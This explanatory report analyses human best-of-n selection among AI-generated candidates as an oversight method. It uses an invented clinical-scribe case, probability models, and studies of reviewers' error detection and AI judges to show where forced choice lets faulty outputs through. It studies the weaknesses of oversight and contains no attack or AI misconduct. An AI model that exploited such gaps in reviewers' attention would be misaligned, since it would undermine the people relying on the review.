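# What human selection among AI-generated candidates catches as an oversight method

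## Choosing among outputs and checking one output

Human selection, or best-of-n, is a form of oversight in which an AI system produces several outputs, called candidates, for the same task and a person picks one to use. The number of candidates is n. In inspection, a person checks a single output against a source, a specification or a standard. Both methods put a human decision between the system and the people who rely on its work, but they stop different errors.

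Suppose a patient tells a clinician about a penicillin allergy, and the clinician raises the patient's daily dose of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, from 2.5 mg to 5 mg. An AI scribe, software that turns a recorded consultation into notes, offers three drafts of the visit summary. Draft A is well organised but gives the new dose as 10 mg. Draft B has the right dose and a clear plan. Draft C also has the right dose, but it is hard to find in a long paragraph. The clinician picks B, which, like the other two, omits the allergy.

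The clinician correctly chose B as the best of the three summaries, but B should not be filed as it stands. It omits the patient's penicillin allergy, so the next doctor to open the record may prescribe amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. Comparing B with A and C can show which summary is best, but it cannot show whether B is acceptable, because all three omit the allergy.

The case is invented, but its errors are common. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes and compared the summaries with checked transcripts. Every product made errors, and missing details accounted for 83.8% of them. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, tested a scribe built on Google's Gemini model on 100 simulated medication interviews. It recorded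 98% of the data points correctly, but its mistakes included entering a 145 mg strength as 160 mg. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries of patient charts and reported missing information more often than invented information. None of these studies asked a clinician to choose among drafts, so they show which errors candidates are likely to contain but not how well choosing among candidates would catch them.

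### Best and acceptable

Let q₁, …, qₙ be the quality of the candidates and t the lowest acceptable quality. Selecting means finding the largest q, which is a relative judgement, while inspecting means deciding whether one candidate has q ≥ t, which is an absolute judgement. If at least one candidate is acceptable, a person who ranks perfectly will always choose an acceptable one. If none is, the same person will always choose an unacceptable one, and comparing the candidates won't reveal the problem. A single quality scale also makes the task look easier than it is, because acceptability often depends on one line, and the best-written draft can still fail on that line.

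Psychologists have argued over this distinction for decades in research on police lineups, as McAdoo and Gronlund (2016) recount in *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition*. In a simultaneous lineup, the witness sees all the faces at once, usually six; in a sequential lineup, the witness sees one face at a time and accepts or rejects each. When Lindsay and Wells first compared the two, 58% of witnesses identified the culprit from a simultaneous lineup and 50% from a sequential one. When the culprit was absent, 43% identified the innocent suspect from the simultaneous lineup and 17% from the sequential one. Wells and colleagues explained that a witness who cannot answer "Is this the culprit?" shifts to an easier question, "Which is the closest?" A lineup without the culprit is like three drafts without the allergy, because one option is always the closest even when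 none is right.

Wixted and Mickes do not accept that explanation. They hold that seeing the faces together makes witnesses more willing to pick somebody. McAdoo and Gronlund tested a version of the disputed theory in which witnesses who fail to recognise the culprit guess blindly. They had people rank faces and looked at the trials where the studied face was not ranked first. If people guess blindly, that face should come second equally often however well they had studied it, but if memory is graded, it should come second more often when they had studied it well. The results fitted graded memory. A ranking therefore carries information even when the top choice is wrong, which makes witnesses' greater willingness to pick somebody the likelier source of trouble. This research concerns memory for faces and bears on reading documents only by analogy.

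People can also mix the two kinds of judgement. *WITNESS*, a computer model of lineup decisions that *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* describes, combines them in a weighted sum. Write s₁ for the strength of the best match and s₂ for the next best. The witness identifies the best match if

a·s₁ + b·(s₁ − s₂) > c,

where a weights the absolute part, b weights the relative part and c is the criterion. The witness rejects the whole lineup if every match falls below a separate rejection criterion, and may otherwise answer "do not know". Set a, b and c all to 1 for illustration. A match of 0.6 beside a next best of 0.1 scores 1.1, and the witness chooses it. A better match of 0.7 beside a next best of 0.6 scores only 0.8, and the witness holds back. If clinicians read drafts in the same way, a mediocre summary could win acceptance because its neighbours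 were bad.

### Where people choose among AI outputs now

Much of the choosing happens in training. Annotators compare two responses to a prompt and mark the better one, a reward model learns to predict those marks, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw two answers side by side and rated their preference on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers kept only the strong ones for testing models. So even when people only have to say which output is better, their choices can be inconsistent if the candidates are close.

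Chatbot users are also given this task. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its site for developers, says that users may occasionally see two responses to their prompt and be asked which they prefer. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that users of the public site vote between the responses of two anonymous models, and that the votes are used to rank the models on a leaderboard. Arena also shares some of this feedback with model developers, according to its *How It Works*. These votes mainly serve the people who build and rank models, and the voter may never use the winning answer.

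Choosing among coding agents' outputs is the closest current parallel to the clinician's choice, because the chosen output goes into use. Cursor's *Worktrees* page documents a command, /best-of-n, that gives one task to several models at once. Each model works in its own copy of the code, and the user picks one result before applying anything to the main copy. OpenAI's *Command line options* page for Codex lists a similar feature, a setting for one to four attempts at a task in the cloud.

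### Terms for errors and for choices

| Term | Meaning | In the visit-summary case |
|---|---|---|
| Commission error | Wrong content that is present in the output | Draft A gives the dose as 10 mg |
| Omission error | Content that should be in the output and is not | The drafts lack the penicillin allergy |
| Differing error | An error that some candidates contain and others do not | Only draft A has the wrong dose |
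| Shared error | An error that every candidate in the set contains | The allergy is missing from A, B and C |
| Miss | An error that is present and that the reviewer does not notice | The clinician reads "10 mg" and passes over it |
| False alarm | Correct content that the reviewer takes for an error | The clinician remembers the old 2.5 mg dose and takes the correct 5 mg for a mistake |
| Detection rate | The share of errors present that the reviewer notices | The clinician notices the wrong dose and none of the three gaps: one error in four, or 25% |
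| Forced choice | A selection in which the reviewer must pick one candidate, even if all are faulty | The software will not close until the clinician picks a draft |
| Reject option | Permission to refuse every candidate | The software has a button for "none of these" |

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, makes the same distinction between commission and omission for legal documents that lawyers draft with AI. A lawyer can look up a fabricated citation because it appears in the draft, but a missing controlling precedent leaves nothing to look up. A small difference in what is written can determine which kind of error it is. Menz and colleagues recorded a scribe error in which a prawn allergy was entered as "nil known". They counted it as a commission error because the record now held a false statement. If the allergy field had been left blank, the patient would have been in much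 the same danger, but a reviewer would have had no false statement to catch.

Some human-factors papers use "omission" to mean that a person monitoring an automated system failed to notice a problem or act on it. Here, an omission error is something missing from the draft, such as an allergy, and a miss is a clinician's failure to notice the gap.

Whether all the candidates share an error depends on which candidates are in the set. In one consultation about prostate symptoms, four of the seven AI scribes that Draper and colleagues tested added a diagnosis the clinician had not given, typically benign prostatic hyperplasia (an enlarged prostate). If a reader had been choosing among drafts from three of those four scribes, every draft would have contained an invented diagnosis. If one of the drafts had come from any of the other three scribes instead, the reader would have had a version without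 an invented diagnosis to compare.

Selection can also remove an error that the person choosing never detected, or leave in place one that they did, which rarely happens in inspection. A clinician who picks draft B for its layout discards the 10 mg dose without noticing it. A clinician who notices that all three drafts omit the allergy, but has to choose one and cannot edit it, has detected the error without removing it. If the clinician could edit the draft and added the allergy, that correction would come from inspection. A good final output is therefore poor evidence that the person who picked it saw what was wrong with the others.

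A reviewer who must choose one output from a set will pick a winner even when none is acceptable. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, two annotators read four candidate replies in each of 400 situations and could mark any number as acceptable, including none. Both annotators rejected all four replies in 20 situations, and at least one annotator did so in 46.

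Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hidden Consensus* that forced-choice data will always contain a winner. They asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge separately whether each of three AI responses to a prompt was acceptable. Participants accepted more than one response in 225 of the 321 resulting sets of judgements, exactly one in 90 and none in 6. The prompts dealt with contested matters such as religion and language policy, and the instructions told participants that there was no single correct answer, so the low rate of total rejection is weak evidence about medication lists. The separate judgements are still useful because a record of only the 321 winners would not have shown whether the other responses were acceptable.

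Several current systems let people decline to choose. NVIDIA allows annotators in its model comparisons to mark both outputs as bad or to skip the pair. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) includes the label "both bad / cannot judge" in its comparisons, which combines rejecting both outputs with being unable to judge them. Separate labels would be better for oversight, because a clinician who knows that all three drafts are wrong needs a new draft, while one who cannot tell needs the recording of the visit.

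### Three jobs for a selection

People may use selection to raise average quality, to keep faulty outputs away from users, or to record that somebody took responsibility. The clinician who picked B raised the quality but let a faulty summary through, and left a record that looks exactly like the record of a careful check.

For average quality there is a neat measure. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied AI judges, not people, but the arithmetic applies to any selector:

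recovery = (average quality of the picks − average quality of random picks) / (average quality of the best candidates − average quality of random picks).

If four answers have quality scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick scores about 0.74 on average and a perfect pick scores 0.90. Recovery is the share of that gap that the selector closes. Across 5,000 prompts with four candidates each, an AI judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference ratings recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain. Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts drew good answers overall, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

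If each of the four answers scored 0.5 lower, at 0.40, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, recovery would not change, because every term in the formula is a difference. A selector can score 100% on this measure even if every output it picks falls below the standard, so a high score is not evidence that selection keeps faulty outputs out.

Keeping them out requires an absolute judgement somewhere in the process, and some developers now collect one alongside the preference. Annotators for *PrivacyAlign* (2026) choose which of two responses they prefer and also label whether each one leaks sensitive information or omits information the task needs. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculate the reward for a search assistant on the Chinese platform RedNote by multiplying a usefulness score by a factor for "bottom-line" requirements such as factual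 grounding. The factor is a geometric mean, so scores of 1, 1 and 0 on three requirements give 0 (or just above it, because the real formula adds a small constant), where an ordinary average would give 0.67. Under such a rule, good layout could not make up for a missing allergy, as it can when annotators are asked only which response they prefer.

The record of responsibility matters most where the law or a profession demands one. Williams describes a model rule that New York's court system adopted in 2026 and that individual judges may apply. It requires people who use AI in a filing to review it carefully and ensure that it contains no fabricated material, and their signature certifies that they did the review. A logged choice among drafts shows that a person chose, but an experiment by Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gives reason to doubt that it shows much more. Fifty people did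 a standard preference task with pairs of AI responses. In 200 trials, the next page displayed the response they had rejected, under a heading that called it their choice, and asked them to justify it. They noticed the swap 9.0% of the time. When they missed it, their justifications matched genuine ones in length and timing. The page showed only one response, so the result does not prove that the original choices were careless, but it does mean that a recorded choice, even with a written reason, is weak evidence that anyone checked the text.

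## How much selection can remove in principle

Even a reviewer who reads every candidate can pass a faulty one to the user. By elementary probability, how often this happens depends far more on how well the reviewer reads than on how many candidates there are.

### One reviewer and n candidates

Suppose an AI system writes n candidates for one task, and each independently contains an error with probability p. A reviewer reads them all and flags each candidate in which they notice an error. They notice an error, when there is one, with probability d, the detection rate, and they never flag a correct candidate. The reviewer then picks at random among the unflagged candidates. If every candidate is flagged, the reviewer picks at random from all of them, because one must still go to the user.

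A candidate contains an error with probability p, and the reviewer notices it with probability d, so the chance that the reviewer finds an error in any one candidate is pd. The chance that the reviewer finds an error in every one of the n candidates is (pd)ⁿ. In that case, any candidate the reviewer picks is faulty, because without false alarms every error the reviewer found is real.

Otherwise at least one candidate looks clean. A candidate looks clean with probability 1 − pd, and it looks clean while containing an error with probability p(1 − d). The share of clean-looking candidates that are faulty is therefore p(1 − d)/(1 − pd), and a random pick among them is faulty with that probability. Together the two cases give the chance that the user receives a faulty output:

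F(n) = (pd)ⁿ + (1 − (pd)ⁿ) × p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

If p = 0.2 and d = 0.5, then pd = 0.1 and the share of clean-looking candidates that are faulty is 0.1/0.9, or 11.1%. With one candidate, F is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 20%, the same as with no reviewer, because the reviewer has to use that candidate. With two candidates, F is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.111 = 12.0%. With three it is 11.2%, and adding more candidates never brings it below 11.1%.

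| Detection rate d | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | Limit as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| 75% | 20.0% | 8.0% | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0% |

These inputs are illustrative. How often people really notice wrong or missing content is a matter for experiments.

Each extra candidate multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by pd. At d = 0.5 that factor is one tenth, so adding a second candidate achieves 90% of what selection can achieve. Extra candidates make it nearly certain that at least one will look clean, but they don't make a clean-looking candidate more trustworthy. A clinician who misses a wrong dose half the time is as likely to miss one in the twentieth draft as in the first.

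Selection can remove at most a share d(1 − p)/(1 − pd) of the faulty outputs, where p is the share of candidates that contain an error and d is the chance that the reviewer notices it. When errors are rare, this share is close to d, so a reviewer who notices half the errors can remove about half the faulty outputs. When errors are common, the share is much smaller. If 80% of candidates contain an error and the reviewer notices half of them, selection lowers the share of faulty outputs only from 80% to 66.7%, even with unlimited candidates. Errors are likely to be common in long documents, which have more places for them to occur.

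*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a more general formula for automatic verifiers, such as unit tests or AI judges, that accept or reject each candidate. Let a be the probability that a candidate is correct and the verifier accepts it, and s the probability that the verifier accepts a candidate, correct or not. If the system generates N candidates and submits a random one of those accepted, the answer is correct with probability (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ). Without false alarms, a is 1 − p and s is 1 − pd, and the expression equals 1 − F(N). As N grows, the probability rises toward a ceiling of a/s, which is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct.

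Real selectors do stall in this way. Iyengar reports that on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the older open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 98% of the problems given very many attempts. A majority vote among the attempts chose the right answer only about 43% of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same limit for AI-written programs checked by human-written unit tests. A weak model cannot match a strong one by trying repeatedly if the tests let wrong programs through.

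### Errors that every candidate contains

The formula assumes that errors are independent across candidates. An error shared by all the candidates, like the allergy missing from all three visit summaries, violates that assumption. The pick then contains the error with probability 1, for every n and d.

Suppose that in 5% of tasks all candidates share the same error, and that the rest follow the model above, with p = 0.2 and d = 0.5. With two candidates, 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.12 = 16.4% of picks are faulty. With unlimited candidates, 15.6% are. Even a perfect reviewer with unlimited candidates would still pick a faulty one in 5% of tasks, because neither more candidates nor better reviewing can remove the shared error.

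A forced choice also fails when all the candidates are wrong in different ways. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens on hard material in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They took maths problems that GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, had answered wrongly, and generated ten new solutions to each. Only 56.4% of the sets contained a correct solution, so no selector could have succeeded on the other 43.6%. A majority vote was right on 25.8% of the problems, and the best of the automatic selectors they tried was right on 35.2%. Because the model had already failed these problems once, the 43.6% figure is higher than an ordinary mix of tasks would give.

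### When reading time is fixed

In the table above, the reviewer gives every candidate the same attention, however many there are. In practice, reading four candidates with the same care takes four times as long as reading one, so a reviewer with fixed time has to read each one faster.

Suppose the reviewer has time to read one draft carefully and, in doing so, misses 25% of errors. Suppose also that each equal slice of reading time catches the same share of the errors still unnoticed. Half the time then leaves 50% unnoticed, because two such halves in a row must leave 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If the reviewer divides the time among n candidates, the detection rate for each is

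d = 1 − 0.25^(1/n),

which is 75% for one draft, 50% for two candidates, 37% for three and 29% for four. With p still at 0.2, the designs compare as follows.

| Design | Detection rate per reading | Faulty outputs | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft, used whatever the reviewer finds | 75% | 20.0% | 1.00 |
| Forced choice among two | 50% | 12.0% | 1.00 |
| Forced choice among three | 37% | 13.6% | 1.00 |
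| Forced choice among four | 29% | 15.0% | 1.00 |
| Two candidates read in turn, taking the first that looks clean | 75% | 8.0% | 1.15 |
| One draft with a reject option and regeneration | 75% | 5.9% | 1.18 |
| The same, with each reading shortened to keep the average at 1.00 | 70% | 7.0% | 1.00 |

When the reviewer must pick one of the candidates, offering two works best in this example, and each additional candidate increases the share of faulty outputs. With eight candidates, 17.4% of outputs would be faulty, and as the number grows, the share rises back towards the 20% that would be faulty without review.

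With a reject option, the reviewer reads one draft carefully, accepts it if nothing seems wrong and otherwise asks for a new one. The share of accepted drafts that are faulty is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd), or 5.9%. The reviewer rejects 15% of drafts, so each accepted draft requires reading 1/(1 − 0.15) = 1.18 drafts on average, 18% more reading than the forced choices use. If the reviewer reads a little faster to offset this, the faulty share rises to 7.0%, still well below the 12.0% of the best forced choice.

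Most of that advantage comes from undivided reading. A reviewer who must accept one of two candidates, but reads the first carefully and opens the second only if the first has a visible error, lowers the figure from 12.0% to 8.0%. Being allowed to refuse both lowers it further, to 5.9%. Reading the second candidate after the first looks clean adds nothing in this model, because all clean-looking candidates are equally good. Iyengar's simulations with programming problems used the same logic, and stopping at the first program that passed the public tests gave about the same success as running the whole planned set while using 5–25% less of the budget.

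*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs mathematically for automatic verifiers. It finds that rejection sampling, which regenerates until a candidate passes, is more accurate than best-of-n for the same amount of computing, and that the two are equally accurate when computing is unlimited. In the formula above, the limit for forced choice at a fixed detection rate likewise equals the rate for reject-and-regenerate.

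### What the comparison assumes

The comparison favours careful reading of one draft partly because it assumes that reading more slowly catches more errors, but for some errors extra time doesn't help. For example, a clinician without the recording cannot tell from the page that the patient said 5 mg, however long they read. If d were 50% at any reading speed, two candidates under forced choice would leave 12.0% of outputs faulty, only slightly more than the 11.1% left by the reject option.

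Iyengar found both situations among AI judges when he compared one check of each answer with the majority verdict of nine. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the extra checks raised the share of correct final answers by 1.2 points with 4 candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. On MATH-500, they changed it by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. A third of the wrong answers there were accepted by at least six of the eight judges in the pool, and asking more judges mostly repeated the mistake.

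The model also leaves out any benefit that forced choice gets from comparison. When two drafts give different doses, the reviewer can see which line needs checking, and the detection rate for that error might then be much higher than half a careful reading would give. For two candidates, F simplifies to p(1 − d(1 − p)), which falls to 5.9% only when d reaches 88%. To close the gap, the reviewer would have to notice 88% of the errors in each candidate while reading at twice the normal speed, compared with 75% when reading one candidate carefully.

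Regeneration has its own favourable assumption, that a new draft is no more likely to be wrong because the last one was. Suppose instead that the 20% average combines two sorts of task. In one task out of ten the system gets every draft wrong, and in the other nine each draft is wrong with probability one in nine. Forced choice among two now leaves 15.6% of outputs faulty, and reject-and-regenerate leaves 12.7%. On the impossible tasks, the reviewer keeps rejecting bad drafts until he or she accepts one by mistake. Of the drafts accepted at the first reading, 5.9% are faulty, compared with 24% of those accepted at the second and 72% of those accepted at the third.

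*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a version of this for AI-written mathematics. The more attempts a model needs before an answer passes the checker, the more likely the pass is false. Human experts who checked accepted answers found the same pattern. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* assigns a penalty to each wrong program that passes its tests, and finds that the best number of attempts can then be small, or zero if the penalty is high enough.

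A reviewer who rejects a draft should therefore have an option besides asking the same generator for another. If the clinician writes the summary by hand after the first rejection, and writes it correctly, the only faulty outputs are those missed at the first reading. Their rate is p(1 − d) = 5.0%, whether or not the drafts share errors.

With the reject option, false alarms mainly add reading time. If the reviewer wrongly flags one correct draft in five, reject-and-regenerate leaves 7.2% of outputs faulty instead of 5.9%, but the average number of drafts read rises from 1.18 to 1.45. With forced choice between two drafts, the faulty share rises from 12.0% to 15.2%. False alarms do more harm when a rejected draft is not replaced. Iyengar examined this case on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, with a coding agent that makes one attempt and an AI verifier that may block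 it. The share of issues resolved fell from 32.5% to 25.1% because the verifier blocked correct fixes and no second attempt followed.

Random picking among clean-looking candidates is the least realistic assumption, since people will take the one that looks best. That could push the result either way, because preferring the best-looking candidate helps only when better-looking candidates are more likely to be right. Iyengar compared picking at random among the answers an AI judge accepted with picking the answer that scored highest on a combined measure. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for the judge's picks. On GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, against 46–49% for a single check by a judge.

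Finally, p and d may be related. A better generator makes fewer errors, but those that remain can be harder to see. Across 17 models writing short programs, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the standard tests rose almost in step with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. If a new system halves p from 0.2 to 0.1 but also halves d from 0.5 to 0.25, the limit for selection falls only from 11.1% to 7.7%. Unit tests are fixed but people can adapt, so it is unclear how large this effect is for human reviewers.

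### When quality is a matter of degree

Many choices are between better and worse, with no single error to find. Measure the true quality of the candidates for one task in standard deviations from their average, and do the same with the reviewer's judgements. Let ρ be the correlation between judged and true quality within one task. If both follow a normal distribution, a candidate that the reviewer places one standard deviation above average is really ρ standard deviations above it, on average. The top-judged of n candidates stands e_n standard deviations above average in the reviewer's eyes, where e_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution. So

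expected gain = ρ × e_n,

with e_n equal to 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight.

For example, if summaries of one visit have a standard deviation of 8 points on a 100-point scale and ρ is 0.5, choosing among four gains 1.03 × 0.5 × 8, or about 4 points, over taking one at random. Doubling from four to eight candidates adds about 1.6 points more. Improving judgement often takes less effort than adding candidates, and two candidates at ρ = 0.5 give about the same gain as four at ρ = 0.27. If the system writes nearly identical candidates, the standard deviation and the gain are both close to zero, whatever ρ is.

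The same arithmetic explains why a reviewer may think the pick is better than it is. At ρ = 0.27, the highest-rated of four candidates appears to be 1.03 standard deviations above average but is actually 0.28 above, because picking the maximum favours candidates that the reviewer has overrated.

Landesberg also gives this formula and infers from it that recovery, the share of a perfect selector's gain e_n that a real selector captures, should equal ρ. For the AI judge in Landesberg's best-of-4 test (GPT-5, from August 2025), the correlation within a prompt was 0.27, well below the overall 0.47. The formula predicts a recovery of 27%, somewhat above the actual 21.0%. The judge picked the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

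Ties explain much of the shortfall. The judge could score answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave two answers the same score in 67% of comparisons. When the top scores tie, the pick is random. On a smaller sample of 500 prompts with five judges, recovery was close to the within-prompt correlation, ranging from 18.6% at a correlation of 0.23 to 69.4% at 0.70.

Recovery also depends on the candidates, and a judge can have a good record of choosing because the bad ones were obvious. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the comparisons, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, though the judge had become no better at telling good answers apart. In a pilot of only 24 prompts, all four candidates came from one model, as they usually do in practice, and recovery by a different judge was 2.2%.

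Asking which of two answers is better can recover information that separate scores lose. Landesberg had the judge compare 7,000 pairs directly. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery in this best-of-2 audit rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The 7,000 included 500 easy pairs, which raise recovery. The 3,662 pairs where separate scores had tied although one answer was better are better evidence. When the judge picked a winner in these pairs, it was right 78.5% of the time. The gain did not carry over to larger sets of candidates. When GPT-4.1-mini compared every pair among four candidates on 100 prompts, its recovery was 12.3%, against 26.2% when it scored each answer separately. GPT-5 also did worse with pairs, by 11 points on 40 prompts.

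Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, found that AI judges also do worse when they pick from a larger set than from a pair. They took the work of AI research agents, which search for evidence and write reports, and made copies with one planted flaw each. A judge had to score the original above one flawed copy in the paired test, and above every one of four to seven flawed copies in the best-of-n test. Accuracy fell most for the long records of the agents' searches and reasoning, and less for the finished reports. Even in pairs, the best judge scored the original report above the flawed copy only 47.5% of the time, with ties counted as failures.

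Landesberg and Wang and colleagues tested model judges, not people, so their numbers can't be used to estimate how well a clinician would do. But the drop in larger sets would probably occur with any reviewer, because part of it is arithmetic. A reviewer who notices half of all flaws and picks at random among the outputs that look clean will choose the sound output 75% of the time when there is one sound output and one flawed one. With one sound output and five flawed ones, that falls to 33%, even though the reviewer is just as good at spotting flaws.

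## Wrong content that reviewers find or miss

The number of faulty outputs that selection can remove depends mainly on the detection rate, which varies widely for wrong content. In experiments, people have noticed close to 90% of some kinds of error and fewer than 10% of others. Nearly all of these experiments gave people one document at a time, usually with errors that researchers had planted so they could count how many people found. The results therefore apply to selection only if a person reads each candidate much as they would read a single draft.

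### How reading hides errors

People miss some errors because they work out what the writer must have meant and read that instead. *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* (Huang and Staub, 2021) reviews research on such errors, including swapped words, as in "The boy on sat the school bus". In Huang and Staub's own experiments, readers failed to notice swaps like this about 14% of the time.

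One explanation treats reading as inference from imperfect evidence. The reader perceives a sentence Sp and tries to recover the sentence Si that the writer intended. By Bayes' rule,

P(Si | Sp) ∝ P(Si) × P(Sp | Si),

where P(Si) is the probability that somebody would mean Si, and P(Sp | Si) is the probability that a slip would turn Si into what the reader perceived. Suppose that writers are 10,000 times as likely to intend "sat on" as "on sat", and that a slip swaps the two words once in 1,000 times. The odds are then about 10 to 1 that the writer meant "sat on", and the reader takes the sentence to be normal.

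The theory predicts which errors people will repair. Readers often supply the missing "to" in "The mother gave the candle the daughter" but rarely ignore the "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", because writers are more likely to drop a small word than to add one by accident. People also make fewer repairs when an experiment contains many implausible sentences, since an odd sentence is then more likely to be what the writer meant.

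According to a rival explanation, readers recognise several words at once and lose track of their order. Huang and Staub doubt this because people seem able to recognise only one of two words flashed very briefly, and because the theory does not obviously explain why readers overlook a missing word.

Whatever the mechanism is, it works before the reader notices anything odd. When people noticed a swap, their eyes lingered on the second of the two words or moved back from it. When they missed it, Huang and Staub found no statistically detectable disturbance on any of six measures of eye movement. Skimming doesn't explain the misses. Slower readers noticed somewhat more swaps (a correlation of 0.34), but a given person read no faster when missing a swap than when reading a correct sentence.

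Huang and Staub left open whether brain recordings would reveal a reaction that eye movements do not. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, using factual errors made by an AI system. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 27 people who were checking descriptions of photographs by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images. Wrong words that people recognised as wrong produced a stronger brain response than correct words within about 100 milliseconds, but wrong words that they went on to accept produced no such early increase. A wrong fact is a different kind of error from a swapped word, and people may miss the two for different reasons. In both cases, though, the reviewer had no moment of doubt to act on, so the fact that a draft seemed to read smoothly is poor evidence that it is right.

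Repair explains only how people miss text that is odd on its face. "Ramipril 10 mg daily" reads normally even when the dose is wrong, so there is nothing to repair. The clinician will catch the mistake only by comparing the figure with the dose they prescribed. Language models write fluently, so most of their wrong content probably reads normally too.

### Misspelled words and wrong words

The easiest wrong content to see is a misspelling that forms no word, such as "trcak" for "track". A real but unintended word, such as "trial" for "trail", is harder to see. Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014), in *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, explain the difference by breaking reading down into smaller tasks. To catch "trcak", a reader only needs to recognise that it isn't an English word, and could do that without following the sentence. Because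 "trial" is a word, the reader has to see exactly which word it is, retrieve its meaning and notice that it doesn't fit in a sentence such as "The hikers walked along the trial".

Schotter and colleagues tracked people's eye movements as they read for comprehension and as they proofread, looking for non-words in one experiment and wrong words in another. Readers normally spend longer on rare words than on common ones, and proofreading for either kind of error widened that gap. They also spend longer on words that are unexpected in the sentence, but that gap widened only when they were looking for wrong words. People therefore adjust how they read to the errors they expect. A reviewer who is looking for typing mistakes may not be checking whether each word makes sense in its sentence, let alone whether the sentence is true.

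*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports detection rates of 81% for simple spelling errors and 66% for more complex ones. In eye-tracking experiments, proofreaders also detected wrong words less often than non-words, and errors in function words such as "of" and "before" less often than errors in words that carry more of the content. Errors in function words can matter, as when a visit summary tells the patient to take a tablet after meals but the clinician said before meals.

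This ranking is discouraging for the review of AI output, because people are best at finding misspellings, which current models rarely produce and any spell-checker would flag.

### Reading much the same text again

Someone who chooses among four drafts of one summary reads much the same content four times. Psychologists have studied this kind of familiarity since at least 1983, when Levy asked in *Proofreading familiar text* whether knowing a passage changes a reader's ability to see visual errors in it. Many people believe that familiarity makes errors harder to see, and that writers are the worst proofreaders of their own work because they see what they meant to write.

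Recent tests have given little support to the belief that people are worse at finding errors in their own writing than in somebody else's. One eye-tracking experiment found no such disadvantage. In another, people first studied their own text until it was overfamiliar. The disadvantage then appeared, but it was weak and not statistically significant.

These null results do not rule out a small effect. They also concern rereading one text, while a person choosing among candidates reads several versions with different wording, and may notice a wrong figure because the previous draft gave a different one. So there is no good reason yet to assume that familiarity alone lowers the detection rate for the fourth draft, though tiredness might.

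### Errors of reasoning

A spreadsheet formula can add up the wrong cells even when every label is spelled correctly and every number looks reasonable. The reader has to redo some of the work to find the error.

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, had 60 information systems students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. They first worked alone, under conditions designed to keep them from rushing, and found 63% of the errors. They then met in groups of three and inspected the spreadsheet again. The groups' lists contained 83% of the errors, but at least one member of the group had already found each listed error alone. One group left out an error that a member had found.

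If three people each had an independent 63% chance of noticing an error, at least one of them would notice it 95% of the time (1 − 0.37³). The observed 83% is lower, which suggests that some errors are hard for everybody to notice. For example, if half the errors had a detection rate of 96% and the other half 30%, the average would still be 63%, but three readers together would find 83%. These two rates are invented to fit the averages, but Panko did find that certain types of error were especially difficult, and that pooling helped most with those.

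Myers (1978), in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, had 59 highly experienced data processing professionals test a small program by seven methods. Reading through the code in a group was as effective as methods that ran the program. Counting both errors found and cost, the most effective methods had two people test the program separately and then pool their findings. Individuals varied a great deal, and each method was better at finding some types of error than others.

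The benefit in both experiments came from collecting everything that anyone noticed. Choosing among candidates by majority vote loses that benefit, because two reviewers who liked the layout can outvote the one who spotted the wrong dose.

Better presentation has helped reviewers less than one might hope. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996) gave 113 MBA students a one-page spreadsheet with eight planted errors in one of five formats. The students found only about half the errors overall. Those with a printed copy found more than those who worked on screen, but took longer. Students who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the results, so access to the evidence did not by itself lead people to use it. Printing each formula under its result did not help them find errors either, though it appeared to reduce false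 alarms.

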